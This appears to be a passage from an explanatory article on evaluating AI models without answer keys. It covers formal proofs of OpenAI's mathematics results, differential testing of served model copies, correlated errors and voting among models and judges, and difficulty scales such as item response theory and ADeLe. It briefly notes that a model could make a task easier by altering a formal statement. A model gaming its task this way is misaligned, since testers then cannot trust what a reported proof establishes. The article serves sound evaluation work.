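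Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out what kinds of problem the model handles badly.

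Even a manuscript with Lean code may lack a formal proof of its main claim. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a count by the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Of 290 theorems released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The Xena Project points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and suspects that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished. A tester who counted every file that Lean accepts as a confirmed result would wrongly count roughly one theorem in eight.

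OpenAI took a different approach in August 2026 and released ten results, each with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. This is much easier to do for ten results than for hundreds.

### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

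A formal proof can establish the right theorem without confirming the accompanying written proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to write and check the Lean version.

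Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, the mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because Lean never checked that step. The paper could contain the kind of sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw the three manuscripts.

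Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their proof uses the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts the successive limits a computation needs to reach an answer. The halting problem, deciding whether a program ever stops, has an index of 1. A tester can run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" afterwards. The answers eventually settle on the correct one, although the tester may never know when they have. Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose has an infinite index, so no finite number of limits is enough.

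This result concerns the hardest possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. The paper's examples of mistranslation, including the Navier–Stokes proof, are more relevant in practice, but they are too few to establish an error rate.

In another case, the dispute is about the theorem itself. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code.

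*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, this form counts only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. If the post is right, Lean can accept every line without confirming the part of the prize problem that OpenAI claimed. To find out, someone has to compare the formal theorem with the official description.

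Agreeing on the formal statement before running the model is safer, because the tester then knows which theorem a successful proof establishes and the model can't make the task easier by changing the statement. The statement still needs review. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a Google DeepMind library of mathematical problems written in Lean, where contributors are encouraged to correct statements that don't match the original problem. A reviewer can also try the statement on simple cases. In the shop example, a price of 3 and a discount of 5 would reveal the mistake.

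### Testing a served copy

A tester can also compare a model with another copy of itself. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and different software can run the same weights. Companies often serve models with software that changes the order of calculations or rounds the weights to save time and memory. Mistakes in this software can make the answers worse even though nobody has retrained the model. The tester looks for these mistakes by sending the same inputs to the served copy and to a reference copy running on slower, trusted software.

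vLLM, a popular program for serving models quickly, has many tests of this kind. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Foundation Cracks*, classified 7,748 tests from vLLM and Transformers, a widely used library for running models. They found that 20.94% of vLLM's tests were differential, often with Transformers as the reference. They warn that vLLM may inherit an error if Transformers gives the wrong output.

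That risk is real, because the Transformers library has had many bugs of its own. Jiang and colleagues studied 230 bugs that its developers fixed in 2024, and 36.52% of them produced wrong results without a crash. The existing tests had detected only 14 of the 230 when the bugs first appeared. This count understates how well the tests work, because it leaves out bugs that developers caught before adding the code to the library.

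The researchers then examined 139 of these bugs to find out why the tests had missed them:

- for 32.37%, no test ran the function that contained the bug
- for 41.73%, tests ran the function but not under the conditions that triggered the bug
- for 25.90%, tests ran the faulty code but didn't recognize the result as wrong

A differential test can help with the last group if the reference is correct, but it can help with the other two only if the tester also finds better inputs. The study covers fixes from 2024, so the percentages may not describe current versions.

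Comparing the text from two copies of a model word for word produces many false alarms. Computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. If the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 40.01% and 39.99%, this can reverse their order. The copies then output different words, and the rest of the text may differ too. A better test gives both copies the same text and checks that their probabilities for the next token match within a tolerance.

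Outsiders often can't see these probabilities and have to compare the quality of the answers instead, which takes many more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%, a tester needs about 3,800 prompts for each copy if the two sets of prompts are independent. Sending the same prompts to both copies usually reduces this number, because they tend to get the same prompts right.

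Serving faults have affected many users. In a postmortem published in September 2025, Anthropic traced weeks of worse answers from Claude to three faults in the systems that ran it. One was a compiler bug that could make the servers discard the most probable next token under certain settings. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

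Public weights complicate the comparison further, because many vendors can run their own copies of a model. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, checks vendors by sending them the same requests it sends to its own service. It compares when the copies call external tools and whether the calls are correctly formatted. A program can easily recognize a badly formatted call, so this test doesn't depend on judging free text.

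Agreement between copies shows only that the serving software hasn't changed the model's behaviour on the tested inputs. If the original model answers 398 for 17 × 24, a perfect copy will give the same wrong answer.

### Beyond the reach of the tool

Language models are useful for the parts of a job that a reference tool can't do. A calculator can multiply 17 by 24, but it can't read an invoice and work out which numbers to multiply. Testing the model only on multiplication can find arithmetic errors but not misread invoices, so the tester should also compare the model's results on complete jobs with results that a person has worked out.

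A model can call a suitable tool when one exists, so comparing the two is most valuable as evidence about problems the tool can't handle, but that evidence is weak. If a model and an algebra system agree on 3,000 random textbook integrals, and the system is correct on all of them, the model's failure rate on such integrals is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This doesn't bound the model's failure rate on integrals the system can't solve, which are probably harder and may have been less common in the model's training data.

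OpenAI's manuscripts have the same problem. Even if Lean confirms the main theorem in every finished formal version, the unformalized results could have a much higher error rate. Some may lack a Lean proof because the mathematics is harder to express formally, or because an attempt to formalize it ran into a gap. Specialists would have to check a random sample of these results to estimate their error rate.

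Testers can sometimes use a checker instead of a reference tool. For example, they can collect integrals that the algebra system can't solve, check the model's answers by differentiating them, and compare the failure rate with the rate on integrals that the system can solve.

If no checker is available, the tester can deliberately restrict the tool. For example, the tester could give the algebra system one second per problem, then rerun it for an hour on each problem it failed to solve. The problems it solves only in the longer run stand in for those it can't solve at all. If the model fails 0.5% of the quick problems and 6% of the slow ones, its failure rate on the quick ones is a poor guide to harder problems. The model's failure rate on problems the tool never solves could be higher still, and estimating it requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the tool.

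## Comparing models with one another

A tester who has neither an answer key nor a reference tool can still give the same problem to several language models and compare their answers. Disagreements show the tester which problems to investigate, but agreement is harder to interpret. If three models read an invoice and all report a total of 408, they may all be right or may all have missed the same discount.

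### What agreement is worth

Suppose three models each get 10% of problems wrong, and the tester accepts any answer that at least two of them give. Suppose also, as a worst case, that models that fail on the same problem give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, exactly two models fail with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and all three fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the majority is wrong on 2.8% of problems. If the models always fail on the same problems, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the tester learns no more than from a single model.

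The table adds two cases between these extremes. Each model still gets 10% of problems wrong in every row.

| Relation between the errors | Majority answers that are wrong | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.14% |
| Some problems are harder for every model | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| All models make the same mistake on 2% of problems | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

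In the second row, a fifth of the problems are hard, and each model gets 40% of the hard problems and 2.5% of the easy ones wrong. The models' errors are independent within each group but correlated across the whole set, because most errors are on the hard problems. The models therefore fail together far more often than in the first row. In the third row, the models fail independently except on the 2% of problems where they all make the same mistake.

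Even that 2% makes unanimous answers about 19 times as likely to be wrong as they would be if the models' errors were independent. Adding more models with the same weakness doesn't help, because they make the same mistake.

Majority voting can also be less accurate than a single model. If each pair among three models gives the same wrong answer on a different 5% of problems, and the models make no other mistakes, each model is wrong on 10% of problems and the majority is wrong on 15%.

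### Programs written by separate people

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output most versions give. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many random inputs and accepting every output they agreed on. This differential test has no oracle, so it works only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake.

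Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the outputs with those of another program they trusted.

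Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, against 127 expected if the failures had been independent. One likely reason is that parts of the task were difficult for everyone. In a questionnaire, the students gave similar answers about which parts were hardest.

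### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using language models in place of the students. A coding agent is a model combined with software that lets it write, run and revise code. They used 23 models with five such software systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the 69 resulting configurations produced one program from the 1986 specification.

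Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve were missing or incomplete, five crashed, and four gave a wrong output. The researchers ran the 48 on one million random cases and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program. As in 1986, a program failed a case if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

To work out how many coincident failures to expect, let pᵢ be the share of cases on which program i failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a case is

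P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₄₈)

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum, over all the programs, of the chance that only that program fails. If P₀ is the probability that none fails, the expected number of cases with two or more failures is 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), or 115.36. The observed number was 429.

This comparison understates how closely the failures were related, because it counts a case once whether two programs or 18 failed on it. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases, and that two others both failed on another ten.

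Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in all 17,296 possible groups of three, counting a failure whenever at least two members failed on the same case. On average, a single program failed on 387.44 of the million cases and a voting triple on 130.99. Of the triples, 11,844 had no failures. The other 5,452 are exactly those in which at least two members share a failure. Of these, 5,406 contain at least two of the 18 programs, and 46 contain both of the other two.

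Voting cut the average number of failures by about two thirds. If failures had been independent, the triples would have averaged only about 0.3 failures per million. Because of shared mistakes, they failed more than 400 times as often as that.

Much of the improvement also came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 cases. Without that program, voting would reduce the average number of failures by only about 30%, from about 173 for single programs to about 123 for triples.

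Most of the shared failures had one cause. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. If the given radius is 6, a program using this method wrongly reports that the points don't fit. This mistake appeared in programs by several agents and in all three languages.

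The 200 acceptance tests were unlikely to expose the admitted programs' failures, which occurred on an average of 0.039% of cases. By the rule of three, passing all 200 tests shows with 95% confidence only that a program's failure rate is below about 1.5%. At the average rate, a tester would need about 7,700 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. A program that fails on 419 cases in a million passes 200 tests 92% of the time. The worst program also passed, although it had only a 12% chance of doing so.

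The experiment used one specification and one program from each configuration, so another task or run could give quite different numbers. The specification has also been public for decades, and the models may have learned from the same solutions to it.

### Shared mistakes on test questions

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to measure whether models choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this using results from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

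| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and this happens more often with accurate models. Random choice is also a low baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. When two strangers both answer a question wrongly, they would probably pick the same option more than a third of the time. For a vote, though, it makes no difference whether models choose the same wrong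 option because of similar training or because the option is tempting.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

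Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The full version of κ uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

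Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher values of κ. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are out of date, but studies from 2026 have also found strongly correlated errors.

Correlated errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. Suppose a judge model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the model it grades gets 30 wrong, including 6 where it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge marks those 6 as correct, so the graded model scores 76% instead of 70%. A perfect model would score only 90%, because the judge would reject its answers to the 10 questions the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated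 stronger ones.

A panel of judges provides less evidence than its size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten provides as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agree. The formula for near-duplicate problems, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), gives the same result for a single group of ten judges with a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about five independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

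A tester who treats the judges' votes as independent will also be too confident in small differences between models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* drew many sets of 100 comparisons between two answers. Counting every vote as separate evidence gave a statistically significant result in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% when each comparison was counted once.

### When voting helps

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on a wider range of programming tasks than Ron and colleagues did. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then combined the rest in groups of three and five. A group passed a test if most of its solutions did, and solved a problem if it passed every test.

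On average, a single solution succeeded 88% of the time, a group of three 90%, and a group of five 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions in a group came from the same model, those shares fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt style made hardly any.

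No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded 98% of the time alone, while the best pair reached 97%. The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty and did not test the largest models of 2026, so these success rates don't apply to other work.

Voting looks worse still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen models answered the benchmark's 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

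Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For example, when the correct answer was "none of the above", they tended to choose a plausible specific option instead. If 15 models with the same average accuracy had failed independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

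Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, and it was almost ten points more accurate than a model picked at random, since the models' average accuracy was only 74.6%. The paper concludes that voting does not help, which is true in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ron and colleagues reported a benefit from voting because they compared triples with the average program. Their best programs never failed in a million cases, so no triple could have beaten them. In all three studies, voting beat the average member but not the best one. Giving every model one vote lets several weaker models outvote a stronger one, and shared mistakes make this more likely.

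The value of voting therefore depends on whether the tester can identify the best model. On the Colombian questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than every other model, so a lawyer with similar questions would do better to use it alone than to follow the vote. All 48 missile programs had perfect scores on their acceptance tests, so those results could not distinguish the program that would fail 10,469 times from the 27 that would never fail. Voting gave some protection against choosing a bad program.

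### Agreement from a shared source

Two systems can also agree because they contain the same component. Cuoq (2013), in *The problem with differential testing*, describes a short C program he wrote to find numbers whose product changes when a computer rounds it twice instead of once. In decimal, for example, 1.2449 rounds to 1.24, but rounding it first to 1.245 and then to two places gives 1.25. Cuoq expected the program to print a long list of examples, but it printed none, whether he compiled it with GCC or Clang.

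The reason was visible in the machine code, where both compilers had replaced the comparison of two differently rounded products with a comparison of one product with itself. Both versions would have passed a differential test, and Cuoq noticed the fault only because he knew that examples should be easy to find.

Cuoq points out that both compilers appeared to use the same back end, LLVM, so this may have been a single bug. The case is consistent with Yang and colleagues' tests with Csmith, in which they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. A tester who counted GCC and Clang as two independent votes would have assumed they were independent from their names, without checking what they had in common.

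*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a data project that compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit. To guard against mistakes, the project calculated each of seven counts twice, once with a Python program that read the catalogue files and once with database queries on a graph built from them. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong.

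The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not. Both methods gave 932, which two rounds of correction reduced to 220. One catalogue uses status codes to record how each phase of an object's flight ended, including codes for docking and explosions. The project listed the codes that meant an object was gone and treated all others as meaning it was still in orbit. The spacecraft Gemini 8, for example, had a docking code in one catalogue and a landing in the other. Both entries were correct but described different events, and the project counted them as a contradiction. Both methods imported the same list, so they produced the same error.

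Rovai then tested whether language models would write a better check. He showed three Claude models the faulty code and asked them for a second way to calculate the count. In 60 of the 75 trials, the prompt asked for an independent method or forbade reusing the code, but 57 of those 60 programs still returned the wrong count, 932. Adding the catalogue's own definitions of the codes made almost no difference, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them returned 932.

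This experiment covers one task and one family of models. Unlike the agents that wrote missile programs from a specification alone, these models had seen the faulty code, so it is not surprising that they followed it. For a more independent check, the tester could give the model the question and the catalogue's documentation without the existing code. The answer could still be wrong, since the project's first correction was also based on a misreading of the documentation, and its count of 261 included 42 false contradictions.

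### Estimating how often models share a mistake

A tester can measure shared mistakes directly by giving the models problems with known answers. If three models compute the totals of 300 randomly chosen invoices and never all give the same wrong answer, the rule of three bounds the rate of unanimous mistakes at about 1%. If they are unanimous on 80% of such invoices, at most about 1.25% of their unanimous answers are wrong. This calculation doesn't assume that the models fail independently, because the tester counted their joint failures instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

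The method becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently when the software must be highly reliable. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion cases. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 30 billion cases without a joint failure.

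Nogueira and colleagues found that failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Models that share no mistakes on 300 ordinary invoices may therefore still agree on wrong totals for unusual ones, which a tester is least likely to have an answer key for.

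## Measuring difficulty and predicting results from it

Suppose a model has read 300 invoices with known totals, and the tester wants to predict how it will do on unusual invoices that nobody has checked. If accuracy falls predictably as invoices get harder, the tester can measure that trend on the checked invoices and extend it to the others. This requires a measure of difficulty that correlates with the model's errors and can be calculated without knowing an invoice's correct total.

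### Four ways to order problems

Testers usually order problems by expert rating, human success, size or the results of models.

| Order | How the tester gets it | Works before anyone has tried the problem? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Specialists read each problem or its solution and choose a level | Yes | Experts judge how hard the problem is for people |
| Human success | A group of people takes the test | No | The order depends on who is in the group |
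| Size | A program counts digits, moves or steps | Yes | Larger problems aren't always harder |
| Models' results | Many models take the test | No | The order can change when new models appear |

Ranking problems by models' own results gives the order of difficulty that fits models best, but somebody has to mark the answers first. For a problem with no known answer, the tester has only expert ratings, the problem's size or a prediction from its text. Size takes the least effort to measure, but it can be a misleading guide to difficulty, as it was for some tasks in nocot-bench.

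Researchers can measure a question's difficulty by the share of people who answer it correctly, but that share depends heavily on who is tested. Most of the public might miss a question about sales tax that nearly all accountants would get right. Researchers also measure difficulty by how much time skilled people need, mainly for long tasks.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare people who have taken different exams. It is a statistical model that places test items and test takers on one scale of difficulty and ability. In a common version, the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly is

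P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(x) means e to the power x. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply success falls as items get harder.

If a model has an ability of 2 and items have a discrimination of 1, P is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, on an item of difficulty 0. P falls to 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4. An ability of 2 therefore means that the model succeeds half the time at difficulty 2. For a 99% chance of success, the difficulty would have to be about −2.6.

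The prediction also depends on the discrimination:

| Discrimination | b = 0 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

To estimate the abilities and difficulties, the tester collects the passes and failures of many models on many items, and a program finds the values that make those results most probable. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the tester has to choose where zero is. The mixed models that NIST demonstrates also estimate ability and difficulty together.

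The method gives the least information about the hardest items and the strongest models, which the tester most wants to measure. If every model fails an item, a higher difficulty estimate always makes the results more probable, so no finite estimate is best. The same is true of the ability estimate for a model that passes every item. The tester can add a prior to get finite estimates, but the prior then largely determines them.

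Multiple-choice items need a further adjustment because even a weak model can guess correctly. With four options, the tester can set the minimum predicted success rate at 25%. The model above would then have a 34% chance (25% + 0.75 × 12%) of answering an item of difficulty 4 correctly.

The basic method also can't predict results on an item outside the original fit, because that item has no estimated difficulty. One extension, the linear logistic test model, calculates difficulty from an item's features. For example, it might add 0.5 for every discount on an invoice and 1.2 for every tax rule. The tester estimates these weights from results on old invoices and can then use them to estimate the difficulty of a new one.

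### Problems that need a second ability

The formula gives each model a single ability, so its predictions can be badly wrong when a problem also requires a different skill. Suppose the tester has measured a model's ability on plain sums as 2, and the arithmetic on a new invoice has a difficulty of 0. The formula predicts a success rate of 88%. But the invoice also requires a tax rule of difficulty 4, and the model's ability with tax rules is only 1. The model applies the rule correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(3)), or about 5%. If it must get both parts right and they are independent, it succeeds on about 4% of such invoices.

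Testing the model on more sums wouldn't reveal the problem, since none of them involves tax. It would only make the estimate of the model's arithmetic ability more precise.

Multidimensional item response theory describes each model by several abilities, so the tester has to decide how they combine. In the invoice example, good arithmetic can't make up for getting the tax rule wrong. In other tasks one ability can replace another, as when someone recognizes a friend by face or voice.

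*AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025), a test of Arabic with 30 questions on each of five skills, provides evidence that language models have several distinct abilities. Across 35 models, spelling and grammar scores correlated at 0.86, but syntax scores correlated with those for the other skills at only about 0.13 to 0.40. Yehia-7B, one of the two best models overall, scored 86.7% on spelling and 53.3% on syntax.

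Syntax may be less separate than the low correlations suggest. On 30 questions, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points from chance alone, and the standard deviation across the 35 syntax scores was about 8. If most of that variation is noise, the syntax scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Still, a model's spelling score is clearly a poor predictor of its syntax score.

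### Human difficulty and model difficulty

A person who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones of the same kind. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested whether this is true of language models, using tasks such as addition and anagrams, whose difficulty for people could be estimated. Problems that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger, more heavily trained models made some mistakes on easy problems, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking their answers. These models also gave plausible wrong answers more often than earlier ones, and declined to answer less often. All the models tested are now obsolete, but later studies have found related problems.

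In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked ten reasoning models to prove 200 statements. The models' average accuracy was 25% on middle-school problems, 28% on high-school problems and 34% on undergraduate problems. Eight of the ten did better on the undergraduate problems than on the middle-school ones.

This order reflects the curriculum, however, and a problem that uses only school mathematics can be very hard. Guo and colleagues left out problems with an obvious solution and included some close to olympiad level. They had people study the reference solutions and sort the problems within each school level into four difficulty levels. Eight of the models scored below 60% on the lowest difficulty level. That is better evidence that these models fail on relatively easy problems, though even those problems aren't trivial because of how they were selected.

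Strict grading may account for some of the failures. The judge was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models tested. Guo and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found that it sometimes rejected a correct proof for citing an unfamiliar theorem. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and results from First Proof's second batch suggest that systems in 2026 write much better proofs.

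In *AraLingBench*, three people labelled each of the 150 questions easy, medium or hard, and the majority decided. The median accuracy of the 35 models was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Qwen3-8B-Base did best on the hard questions, scoring 73.1% on them and 58.0% on the easy ones.

Zbib and colleagues conclude that model difficulty diverges from human difficulty. They suggest that some hard questions use constructions that are common in the models' training text. That is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish that the human order of difficulty is reversed for models. With only 26 hard questions and 50 easy ones, the difference between a single model's two scores has a standard error of about 12 points. Testing 35 models helps less than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions. The leading models also followed the human order,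 scoring about 76% on easy questions and 69% on hard ones. The results do show that the human difficulty labels were of little use for predicting the accuracy of a typical model in the study, which had at most 70 billion parameters.

A tester could instead ask the model how hard a problem is. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The passage changed neither the correct answer nor the steps needed to reach it. Each model answered every version several times, giving 45,402 graded responses.

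The models answered 58.7% of the clean versions correctly. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Yet on average the models rated the versions with the passage as easier. The drop was also largest on problems the models rated as easy. A tester who used these ratings to decide which answers to check would therefore miss many of the failures the passage caused.

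This result shows that a problem can become harder for a model even when the required reasoning stays the same. An expert who rated the problem by its solution would give both versions the same level. The result covers only one kind of change to one kind of problem, so a model's ratings may still be useful for comparing ordinary problems.

Models released since 2025 still fail on some easy problems. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes satisfies a simple request but fails a close variant of it. In Akimitsu's experiment, models got the easiest clean problem wrong in about five of 380 attempts (1.3%). Some of those five could be grading errors, since two judge models disagreed on 2.4% of a sample of responses. Neither study covers models released after early August 2026. The strongest of these probably fail on easy problems less often, but confirming a very low failure rate would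 take thousands of easy problems.

### How ADeLe rates problems and models

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is an attempt to replace a single scale of difficulty with many. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and Nature published the final version in April 2026. The lead author, Lexin Zhou, was also the lead author of the 2024 study on easy problems.

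The method starts with 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 with examples. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely the problem is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete it.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. For example, in one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A program calculates a nineteenth score, unguessability, from the number of answer options.

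The volume scale measures an item's length separately from the reasoning it requires. Ten simple additions graded as one item require no harder mathematics than a single addition, but a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. On a single difficulty scale, the longer item would look like harder mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues place an item at difficulty level n if a random group of 10^n people has a 95% chance of including at least one who answers it correctly. This implies that about 26% of people succeed at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. The researchers had GPT-4o estimate the ratings instead of giving every item to thousands of people, and they compared its estimates with human ratings.

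The researchers then run a model on the items and draw a success curve for each ability. To measure quantitative reasoning at level 3, they keep only the items that require level 3 in that ability and no more than level 3 in any other. This stops an obscure legal question with a little arithmetic in it from counting as evidence about arithmetic. They fit a logistic curve, as in item response theory, to the share of correct answers at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

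The tester can compare a model's profile of the 18 abilities with the demands of a new item. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four abilities. A model with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail an item with the demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is two levels too low. The invoice with the tax rule is an example of the same problem.

Turning the comparison into a probability is harder. If the logistic formula applies to each ability with a discrimination of 1, the model's chances of meeting the four demands are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the model must meet all four and they are independent, it succeeds 7% of the time. The ordinary average of the four chances is 67%, and their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 52%. Zhou and colleagues tested several averages and found one between these two the most useful for ranking items, although any average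 lets strong abilities partly offset a missing one.

The more accurate method uses past results to train a random forest, a separate predictor that combines the outputs of many decision trees. It estimates the language model's chance of success on an item from that item's 19 numbers. It can learn that a shortage of one ability matters more than a surplus of another.

### How well ADeLe predicts

Zhou and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers tested the predictors on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it.

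The table gives results for a single predictor that covers all 15 models in the study. Separate predictors for each model performed very similarly. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Ratings used | Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | Average of 15 | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |
| All 19 | GPT-4o | 0.883 | 0.857 | 0.799 |
| All 19 | OpenAI o1 | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.671 |

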